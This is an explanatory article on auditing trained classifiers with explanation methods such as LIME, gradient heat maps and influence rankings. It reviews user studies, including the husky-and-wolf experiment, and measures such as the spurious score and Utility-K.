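# Explanation interfaces for auditing what a model has learned

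## What it means to audit a model through explanations

A machine-learning model learns its rules from data rather than having them written by a person. A classifier that sorts X-ray images into "arthritis" and "no arthritis" is a very large set of numbers, which training has adjusted until the outputs match the labels. Reading the numbers does not reveal why the classifier gave a particular answer. Researchers in explainable AI build methods that try to explain this. One use of these methods is to audit a trained model, which means investigating it for behaviour its makers did not want. The auditor may be a person or, as is now common with language models, another AI system.

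An explanation is a statement, picture or set of examples that gives an account of why a model behaves as it does. When a model predicts flu, the explanation might be a short list of the patient's symptoms, with "sneeze" and "headache" counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" against it. The explanation interface is the display and controls a person uses to read, question and act on explanations. It could show the same list as a bar chart, or beside a button that removes a symptom and reruns the model.

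A model with high accuracy can still need an audit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Explanations of its predictions highlighted words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on a separate set of web pages about the same two subjects.

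"Posting" is a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital's tag on a hand radiograph, which may predict the patient's age but has no clinical bearing on it. They add that identifying a signal as spurious requires domain knowledge, so examining the model alone is not enough.

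An explanation is useful to an auditor only if it is at least partly faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider full faithfulness practically unattainable because any explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

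### From a trained model to a decision

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs. Catching the problem takes several steps, and she can go wrong at each of them. She has to run an explanation method on some images, read the display, form a hypothesis about what the network uses, test it, and decide whether the hospital should have the model.

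The auditor first chooses which radiographs to examine. If none of them carries a tag, no explanation of them can point to one.

An explanation method may be unable to express a model's flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which explains a model's label for an image by pointing to patches of the image. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible. A method can also suggest a flaw that the model doesn't have. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps, which colour the parts of an image by their supposed contribution to the output, and found that they tended to mark a tag in the image even for models that did not rely on it.

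A display that printed every parameter of the network would be perfectly faithful but useless, as *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out, while a drastic simplification is easy to grasp but may mislead.

Even when a good display highlights a corner of the radiograph, the engineer has to infer the rule behind the prediction. The network might be using the tag, the edge of the bone beneath it, or just the brightness of that corner, and she will tend to choose the explanation she expected.

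A test can separate these possibilities, because she can change the input and see what happens. Adebayo and colleagues formalise one such test as a spurious score. Take images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to the class associated with the tag, call it *j*. Paste the tag in, and count how often the prediction switches to *j*:

score = P( model predicts *j* with the tag added | model did not predict *j* without it )

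In the experiments, a model that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and a model that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. Without running the test, an auditor can only guess whether a model relies on a signal. An auditor who runs it can still get a wrong answer, for example by pasting in a tag that doesn't look like the real ones or by watching the wrong class.

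Someone then has to judge separately whether the flaw is bad enough to withhold the model, and people who have seen the same flaw may disagree.

### Auditing a model and deciding a single case

An auditor uses explanations to learn how a model behaves across cases, including ones it has not yet processed. Most people who see an explanation have a narrower aim, like a doctor deciding whether to act on the model's output for one patient. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish trust in a prediction from trust in a model.

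Auditing and decision support seem to call for different explanations. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI to rate twelve qualities of an explanation for several uses. Completeness, meaning that the explanation either covers everything the model uses or holds for many of its outputs, ranked third for auditing and last for decision support. A group of 32 crowd workers ranked it third for auditing and tenth for decision support. These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks, not measurements of performance, but they make sense because a doctor can ignore the parts of the model that don't affect her patient, while the flaw an auditor is looking for may be in those parts.

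Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, follow the model when it is right, and make better decisions. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output, so an auditor who believed them would be misled about every case. A study in which explanations improve people's decisions is therefore not evidence that the same explanations would expose a flaw in the model.

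An explanation can also be useful for an audit without helping someone decide an individual case. Learning that a wolf classifier relies on snow may be decisive for an audit, but it is little help in deciding whether the animal in one particular snowy photograph is a wolf.

Much of the literature is about supporting decisions rather than auditing models. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies and lists 15 that measured the detection of undesired behaviour. It treats this separately from how well people and AI perform a task together. The imbalance is greater in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that decision support was the most common use and cites only one study for model auditing, in which health experts inspected a model and could remove risk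 functions they found problematic.

### The husky and wolf study

The best-known experiment on finding a flaw through explanations comes from the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, which introduced a method called LIME. LIME explains one prediction of any classifier. Given a photograph, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these records, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and highlights the patches that pushed the output towards the predicted class. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

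L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier *f* in the neighbourhood of the photograph, π defines that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such highlights lead people to a flaw. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

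The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students answered whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's highlights and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

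| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who named snow at the start had all speculated about other patterns too, and the group became much more certain after seeing the highlights. After the explanations, only two students failed to name snow, but three still trusted the classifier. At least one student therefore found the flaw and trusted the classifier anyway, though the paper does not mention this.

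What the study cannot do is separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look. Every student saw the bare photographs first, had to think about how the classifier worked, and then went through the same ten pictures again. Some of them might have noticed the snow the second time with no highlights at all, and there was no group to measure how many. Colin and colleagues note another missing comparison, a group that sees highlights unrelated to the model, since any decoration might make people look harder. (In their own experiments on a similar husky and wolf task, which had such a group, three of the six kinds of heat map they tried did help people predict the classifier's outputs.)

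The students also did not see a sound classifier. A display that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall in trust from ten to three.

The flaw was also easy to spot. It covered much of the picture, governed the predictions throughout, and was revealed by two of the ten photographs, which is presumably how 12 students noticed it unaided. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The study suggests that explanations can help people with some training notice a visible flaw, but it is weak evidence about flaws that are rare or that nobody would recognise on sight.

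### Suspected and unsuspected flaws

An auditor who suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag can collect radiographs with and without it, ask for explanations of the class she thinks it affects, and compare them. Without that suspicion, she does not know which images or class to examine, and she may not recognise the problem even when an explanation shows it. Experiments that give participants the right images test only the easier case, in which the auditor already has a suspicion to check.

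Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious signal. One group knew about the possible signals beforehand and the other did not. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, as a control, the predictions alone.

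Without the warning, no kind of explanation led participants to conclusively reject the flawed classifiers. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Even with the warning, only participants who saw scores for named concepts, such as a stripe pattern, rejected the flawed classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

The researchers also looked for a cause that does not depend on the participants. They compared explanations from flawed and sound models on images without the spurious signal, because an unsuspecting auditor mostly sees such images. If the two sets of explanations look alike, the auditor cannot use them to tell that a model is flawed. The researchers concluded that none of the methods could reliably detect an unknown spurious signal from these images.

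One user study with dog photographs is not conclusive, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes its conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. The paper proposes a score for how well a method detects these signals, which can be compared across all types of method. Even a good score would not show whether a person looking at the display notices anything.

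### Why researchers plant flaws

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's defects, so when an audit finds nothing, there is no way to tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. Researchers therefore plant flaws, or unwanted behaviours, in models so that they know what an audit should find and can count what it misses. The snow was a planted flaw, and so is a trojan, in which a specific trigger in the input causes a wrong output.

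Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that planting a flaw is harder than it sounds, because the model has to learn the flaw and someone has to check that it did. In one example, they removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film-review sentences, so that the word appeared only with praise in training. The resulting model scored 47.5% on test sentences containing "movie", no better than chance, which showed that it had learned the shortcut.

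The flaw should also look natural. Earlier researchers inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones at random places. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so a participant who read a few could guess the flaw without any explanation, which defeated the purpose of the experiment.

Idahl and colleagues also object that many experiments show participants only cases that contain the flaw, which makes the explanation look more effective than it is. In their example, fewer than 3.3% of the test sentences contain "movie", so somebody who reads ten sentences drawn at random has less than a three in ten chance of seeing the flaw even once, however good the highlighting is. Success rates from hand-picked cases are best read as an upper limit on what an auditor would achieve with a real dataset.

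### Three levels of evaluation

An explanation can be tested without an auditor, or without any person at all. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a classification of explanation tests that much of the field has since adopted.

At the most demanding level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help or, in an audit, an engineer looks for faults in a model that a hospital plans to use. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez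 and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used.

The husky and wolf study belongs in the middle category, human-grounded work, because it involved real people but used a toy classifier and ten photographs. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, likewise gives an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues as its example of this kind of work.

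The more demanding kinds of evaluation have produced much less evidence. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations in explainable AI involve people, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that application-grounded evaluation is rare in research on language processing because it takes a long time and has to be designed anew for each application. Easier evaluations are not a safe substitute. Colin and colleagues found that standard faithfulness scores for heat maps were poor predictors of how much the heat maps helped people.

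Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that application-grounded studies use as a baseline how well explanations produced by people help other people do the same task. The husky and wolf study did not have this baseline. Comparing an automatic method only with no explanation can show that the method is better than nothing, but not whether someone who had studied the model would have explained it better.

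## What makes an explanation understandable, and how understanding is measured

Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* because he thought most people who build explanation methods relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

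A survey of research on explanation found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" usually has an alternative in mind, such as "husky". *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same survey, notes that this often makes the question easier to answer. The explainer only needs to know what separates the two cases and can leave out the causes they share.

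An explanation that leaves out the causes shared by two possible outputs can hide a flaw from an auditor. Suppose a classifier relies on snow to recognise both wolves and polar bears. Snow would appear in an explanation of why it chose "wolf" rather than "husky", but not in an explanation of why it chose "wolf" rather than "polar bear", because snow counts equally for both.

People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a great many, and Miller stresses that cognitive biases influence the choice. A short list is easier to take in, but a display of the five most influential features will omit the hospital tag if it ranks sixth.

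Miller also reports that people find statistical patterns unsatisfying without a cause, and that explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes. An auditor may have to work with such patterns anyway. If a model nearly always classifies radiographs with a tag as "arthritis", that is a useful lead even if it doesn't feel like an explanation.

Miller's survey concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, while an auditor wants to know how a model behaves in general. Its findings are a guide to what people ask for and accept. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations with the qualities it describes help anyone work out a model's rules.

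### Length and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote the explanations by hand as sets of if-then rules, such as "if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, serve dairy or vegetables". The rules described imaginary aliens so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. An imaginary system recommended food in one version and medicine in the other.

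Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether a change to one observation would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions.

The rule sets differed in length, in how often the same condition appeared, and in how many new concepts they contained. A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. The combination can be named and defined on a separate line, or spelled out each time.

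New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about one second for each extra line. Repeating a condition had no statistically reliable effect, and the effect of length was reliable in only one of the two versions. Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out. The researchers suggest that named concepts may make the rules harder to scan. Coining terms to tidy up an explanation may therefore make it slower to use.

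None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. The researchers had asked people to put accuracy before speed, and they think the added difficulty slowed people down instead. If the six seconds carried over to an audit, one additional concept in each of 500 explanations would add 50 minutes to the auditor's work.

The experiment measured only how hard it was to use a complete and true explanation. The rules fully described the imaginary system, so nobody had to discover anything missing from them.

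### Small models that people can see

When a model is small enough, people can look at the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total to test whether this helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

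In the first experiment, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same facts about them. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

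People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had planned to test the advantage of the small visible model, but they noticed the disadvantage of the large one only afterwards. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

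Seeing the weights did not help people correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants had written down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people correct the price less if they hadn't seen the message, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

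These participants were laypeople trying to estimate a price, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers used the weights more as an auditor would. They saw that the model overvalued additional bathrooms and designed the odd apartment to trigger that error. Seeing the same weights made it harder for participants to notice the mistake.

### Predicting the model's output

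Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two ways to test it.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output after a given change to the input. With the arthritis classifier, a person doing forward simulation would predict the model's answer for a new radiograph. In counterfactual simulation, they would predict whether a radiograph labelled "arthritis" by the model will keep that label after someone removes the hospital tag.

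The counterfactual question is closer to an audit because answering it requires the auditor to make a claim about what the model relies on. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that people edit the input until the output changes. Hase and Bansal asked people for predictions instead, because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers.

In both tests, an explanation of the output participants have to predict may give the answer away. LIME's display, for example, can include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore used separate examples for learning and testing in the forward test, and explained only the original input in the counterfactual test.

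If a model is usually right, participants can predict its outputs well without understanding it, because they can just give the correct label. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. They also compared participants' accuracy on the same examples with and without explanations.

Researchers now also use these tests on language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual version to two kinds of natural-language explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human observers and AI judges, whose results have to be kept separate.

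### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Their study used two classifiers. One sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output very probably stays the same; a similar training example; a series of edits that would reverse the output; or a combination of all four. Students first predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again after seeing the explanations. Ten returned for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation.

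The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each dataset column combines both simulation tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
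| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on income records and for the similar example in the counterfactual test. Even these estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the first of about 2 to 20 points. With twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so two significant results are weak evidence. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods are useless, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

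As in the husky and wolf study, everyone first saw the examples without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from a second look.

In one of the failures on a counterfactual question, the classifier had judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film to be positive. The edited sentence replaced that word with "teary", changed two others, and came out negative. Anchor's explanation of the original output was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the output would probably stay positive as long as that word was there. The explanation didn't show what would happen without the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this sentence were correct. An explanation that identifies what is enough for an output may leave out what the output depends on, which an auditor needs to know to predict the effect of a change.

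### Utility-K

Colin and colleagues turned forward simulation into a score that compares people who learned with explanations and people who learned without them. They call it Utility-K, where *K* is the number of training examples each person studies:

Utility-K = P( ψ_K(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ) / P( ψ_0(*x*) = *f*(*x*) )

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for a new image *x*. The numerator is the probability that a person who studied *K* examples with explanations predicts that output. The denominator is the same probability for a person who studied the same *K* examples without explanations. (The zero in ψ_0 means no explanations, not no examples.)

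Suppose people who have studied 15 photographs with heat maps correctly predict 78% of the model's new outputs, while people who have studied the same photographs without heat maps correctly predict 65%. Then Utility-15 is 0.78 / 0.65 = 1.2. If the heat maps had misled people and lowered their accuracy to 52%, the score would be 0.8. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

The researchers measure the score at several values of *K* and combine the results into one Utility score. They formally define Utility as the area under the curve, but each figure they report is the average of the separate ratios.

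A ratio doesn't show how well people did in absolute terms, and its maximum depends on the task. If people already predict 90% of the outputs without explanations, perfect prediction with explanations gives a score of only 1.11.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. The husky and wolf task used a classifier that relied on the background. The leaf task used a classifier that separated two plant families people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to learn which details the classifier used. The fox task used a general image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

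Each participant did one task with one of six kinds of heat map, a control map, or no explanation. The control map marked whatever stood out visually in the picture and did not depend on the classifier. The original husky and wolf study had no such comparison.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. The new images had no heat maps, but participants could look back at the five they had studied, so they had less to remember. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants could not succeed by recognising the animal.

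| Task | Utility of the six heat maps | Significantly better than no explanation | Utility of the control map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.06 to 1.34 | 3 of 6 | 0.95 |
| Two plant families | 1.05 to 1.13 | 3 of 6 | 1.02 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.90 to 1.00 | None | 0.94 |

On the husky task, people who had seen the best heat map, Grad-CAM, correctly predicted 84% of the outputs in the last round, compared with 63% for people without explanations. This is better evidence than the original study of the same flaw, because different people saw different displays and a control map did not produce the benefit. However, participants had to predict outputs and did not have to name the snow or decide whether to trust the classifier.

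Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. One of the two heat maps that tied for best on the leaf task was among the least useful on the husky task, and none helped on the fox task. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that heat maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. He helped run these experiments, so his conclusion is not independent support.

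The heat maps may have failed on the foxes because the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people learn where to look but not how the ears differ. This similarity was a better predictor than the maps' faithfulness or complexity, neither of which explained the failure. The researchers measured complexity by how well a heat map compresses as an image file, and simpler maps were more useful on the husky task. The evidence for the similarity explanation is a correlation across only three tasks, so it is plausible but not established.

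Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because people with the control map did worse than people with no map. Their results support this only weakly. On leaves, people with the control map did slightly better than people with no map, and on the fox task the differences among all eight groups were small enough to be due to chance. The control map does show that attention alone does not explain the gains from the best heat maps.

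### Recent results with the same measure

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the husky and fox tasks but replaced the leaves task with one on otters and beavers. They analysed responses from 465 people. Their method, also called VisionLogic, marks the regions of a picture that support an internal feature behind the model's prediction. They checked each region by blurring it to see whether the feature switched off.

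VisionLogic scored 1.25 on the husky task, significantly better than no explanation, the control map and two earlier methods that also display visual patterns. The earlier methods scored 1.01 and 0.89. VisionLogic scored 1.10 on the otter and beaver task, where the highest possible score was about 1.12 because people without explanations already predicted about 89% of the outputs.

No method beat having no explanation on the fox task, where VisionLogic scored 0.98. The irrelevant control map scored 0.92 on huskies and 0.93 on foxes, close to Colin and colleagues' results. Two sets of participants have therefore done somewhat worse with irrelevant maps than with no explanation on these two tasks, which is stronger evidence that such maps do harm than the original results alone.

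The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable because the new fox task was evidently much easier. People without explanations predicted about 86% of the outputs on it, compared with about 60% on the old one. Geng and colleagues were also testing their own method. Their study suggests that better displays can still improve people's predictions when a model relies on an obvious background, but it provides no evidence that the harder problem has been solved.

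### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they understand an explanation takes much less effort than testing them. Hase and Bansal did both by having students rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and then predict the output for an edited input.

Students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably predict how accurate the students would be. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Students also gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. There may be a small association, but ratings that might be unrelated to accuracy are a poor basis for choosing an audit tool.

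Confidence was not a much better measure in the apartment experiments. In the first, people rated their confidence in the visible two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

Satisfaction may reflect effort more than understanding. In Lage and colleagues' study, people preferred explanations that took them less time. The researchers point out that workers on the platform earn more per hour when they finish faster, which alone gives them a reason to prefer short explanations.

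A heat map that highlights the joint may also satisfy an auditor simply because she expected the arthritis classifier to rely on it. If she has to predict the classifier's output when the joint is covered, she can find out that her expectation was wrong.

### Why good predictors can miss a rare flaw

Accurately predicting a model's outputs is better evidence of understanding than satisfaction with an explanation, but the strength of that evidence depends on which inputs are tested. If a trojan changes a classifier's output on one photograph in a thousand, an observer who knows everything about the classifier except the trojan would still predict 99.9% of its outputs correctly. An explanation that revealed the trojan could raise this only to 100%, for a Utility score (the ratio of the two accuracies) of about 1.001.

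A test of ordinary size would probably not detect even that. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues each predicted a model's output on 21 new images. A random sample of 21 inputs to this imaginary classifier would have about a 2% chance of including any image with the trigger.

Researchers can make errors more common in the test, as they did when they balanced right and wrong outputs, but they can only include errors they know about. Counterfactual questions have the same limit, because somebody must think of the hospital tag before they can ask what happens without it.

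A person who correctly predicts a flawed output may still not see anything wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this happened with the three-bathroom apartment. People who knew the two weights could work out the model's inflated price, and they may then have stayed close to it when they gave their own.

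## Heat maps and influential training examples

An auditor who wants to know what a classifier relies on can look at a heat map of the image it is classifying or at a ranking of influential training examples, the training images that did most to shape its output. Researchers developed the versions of these tools described here between about 2010 and 2017. The main tests of whether they expose flaws date from 2020 and 2022, and a partial retest followed in 2026.

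### Making a gradient heat map

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A gradient heat map shows how sensitive one of those scores is to each pixel. The software runs a radiograph through the network, takes the score for one class, and works out how fast that score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient. Training a network already requires a procedure for computing such rates, called backpropagation, which gives the gradients for every pixel in a single pass back through the network. The software then drops the signs and colours each pixel by the size of its gradient:

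M(*x*) = | ∇ₓ F_c(*x*) |

Here *x* is the image and F_c is the score for class *c*. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient is 5. If the same change to another pixel lowers the score by 0.05, the gradient is −5, but the pixel gets the same colour. So the map doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. It also covers only very small changes, so it doesn't give the output for a radiograph with the tag removed.

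Several methods modify this procedure. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added (50 in the experiments below). Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, usually all black, and adds up the gradients as the picture fades in. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's difference from the starting image. If that image is black, black pixels in the picture get no importance, however much the network depends on them.

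Guided backpropagation produces clean-looking maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even after the upper layers had lost everything they learned, so the maps cannot reveal much about what those layers learned.

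An auditor looks at any of these maps one image at a time and forms a hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) describe two ways this could reveal that a model relies on a hospital tag. The auditor may see that the tag is highlighted in a radiograph that has one, or notice something odd about the map for a radiograph without one. Either way, she has to ask for the map of the class that the tag predicts, because the score for another class may not depend on the tag.

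### Ranking training examples

The most direct way to measure a training image's influence is to remove it, train the network again and see how the output changes. Doing this for each of thousands of images usually takes too much computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, a method from statistics that estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight.

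The calculation uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For a test image *x*_t and a training image *x*_i, the influence is

I(*x*_t, *x*_i) = −∇ℓ(*x*_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*_i)

The gradients are with respect to the network's parameters rather than the pixels. The term on the right, ∇ℓ(*x*_i), is the direction in which the training image pushes the parameters. H is the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and its inverse adjusts the push for how much it would raise the loss on the other examples. The term on the left converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the test image. A negative result means that giving the training image more weight would reduce the loss on the test image. The software repeats this for every training image and sorts the results.

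Because these estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network in their 2022 experiments, then ranked the training images by their influence on it. The rankings therefore explain the original network only indirectly, through a linear model whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

If a bone-age classifier has learned anatomy, the most influential training images for a radiograph of a young child should be other radiographs of children of that age. If the test image and the top-ranked training images all carry a hospital tag, the auditor has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag. She still has to notice what the images have in common, since the ranking only orders them by influence.

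### A worked spurious score

To test these displays, Adebayo and colleagues needed models known to rely on a spurious signal and others known not to. They used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each dataset, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. For the hand radiographs, that class was pre-puberty.

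They then checked each model with the spurious score, the chance that adding the signal flips an image to the associated class. Suppose an auditor has 200 hand radiographs without tags, and the classifier assigns 40 of them to pre-puberty. She sets those 40 aside because they cannot switch to a class they are already in. If she kept them, a classifier that ignored the tag would still score 40/200, or 0.2. She then pastes the tag onto the other 160 and runs the classifier again.

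If the model now classifies 144 of the 160 as pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.85, so the model counts as relying on the tag. If only 12 switch, the score is 0.075, which is below 0.1. The model then counts as normal if it also scores below 0.1 for the other signals and classes.

The experiments compare models at the two extremes, where a difference should be easiest to see. A model that switched on 80 of the 160 images would score 0.5 and belong to neither group, although a hospital would want to know about it.

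### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The researchers defined three measures that each compare two sets of explanations. For heat maps, they used a standard index of how alike two images look. They interpreted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- The known-signal measure takes a flawed model's maps of images with the signal and compares them with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
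- The cause-for-concern measure compares flawed and sound models on images without the signal, which are all that an unsuspecting auditor may have. A high score is bad.
- The false-alarm measure compares flawed and sound models on images with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model's maps would make it look flawed.

The table gives the averages for the hand radiographs.

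| Measure | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Heat maps of flawed models marked the tag, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps largely failed on the blurred background, which is spread across the image and has no outline to highlight.

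The evidence on false alarms is more troubling. The researchers also took models that did not rely on the tag and compared their maps of tagged images with the ideal map that marks only the tag. Similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the method and the images. On dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of these models scored 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for models that did use the tag, so somebody looking at such a map could not have told which kind of model produced it.

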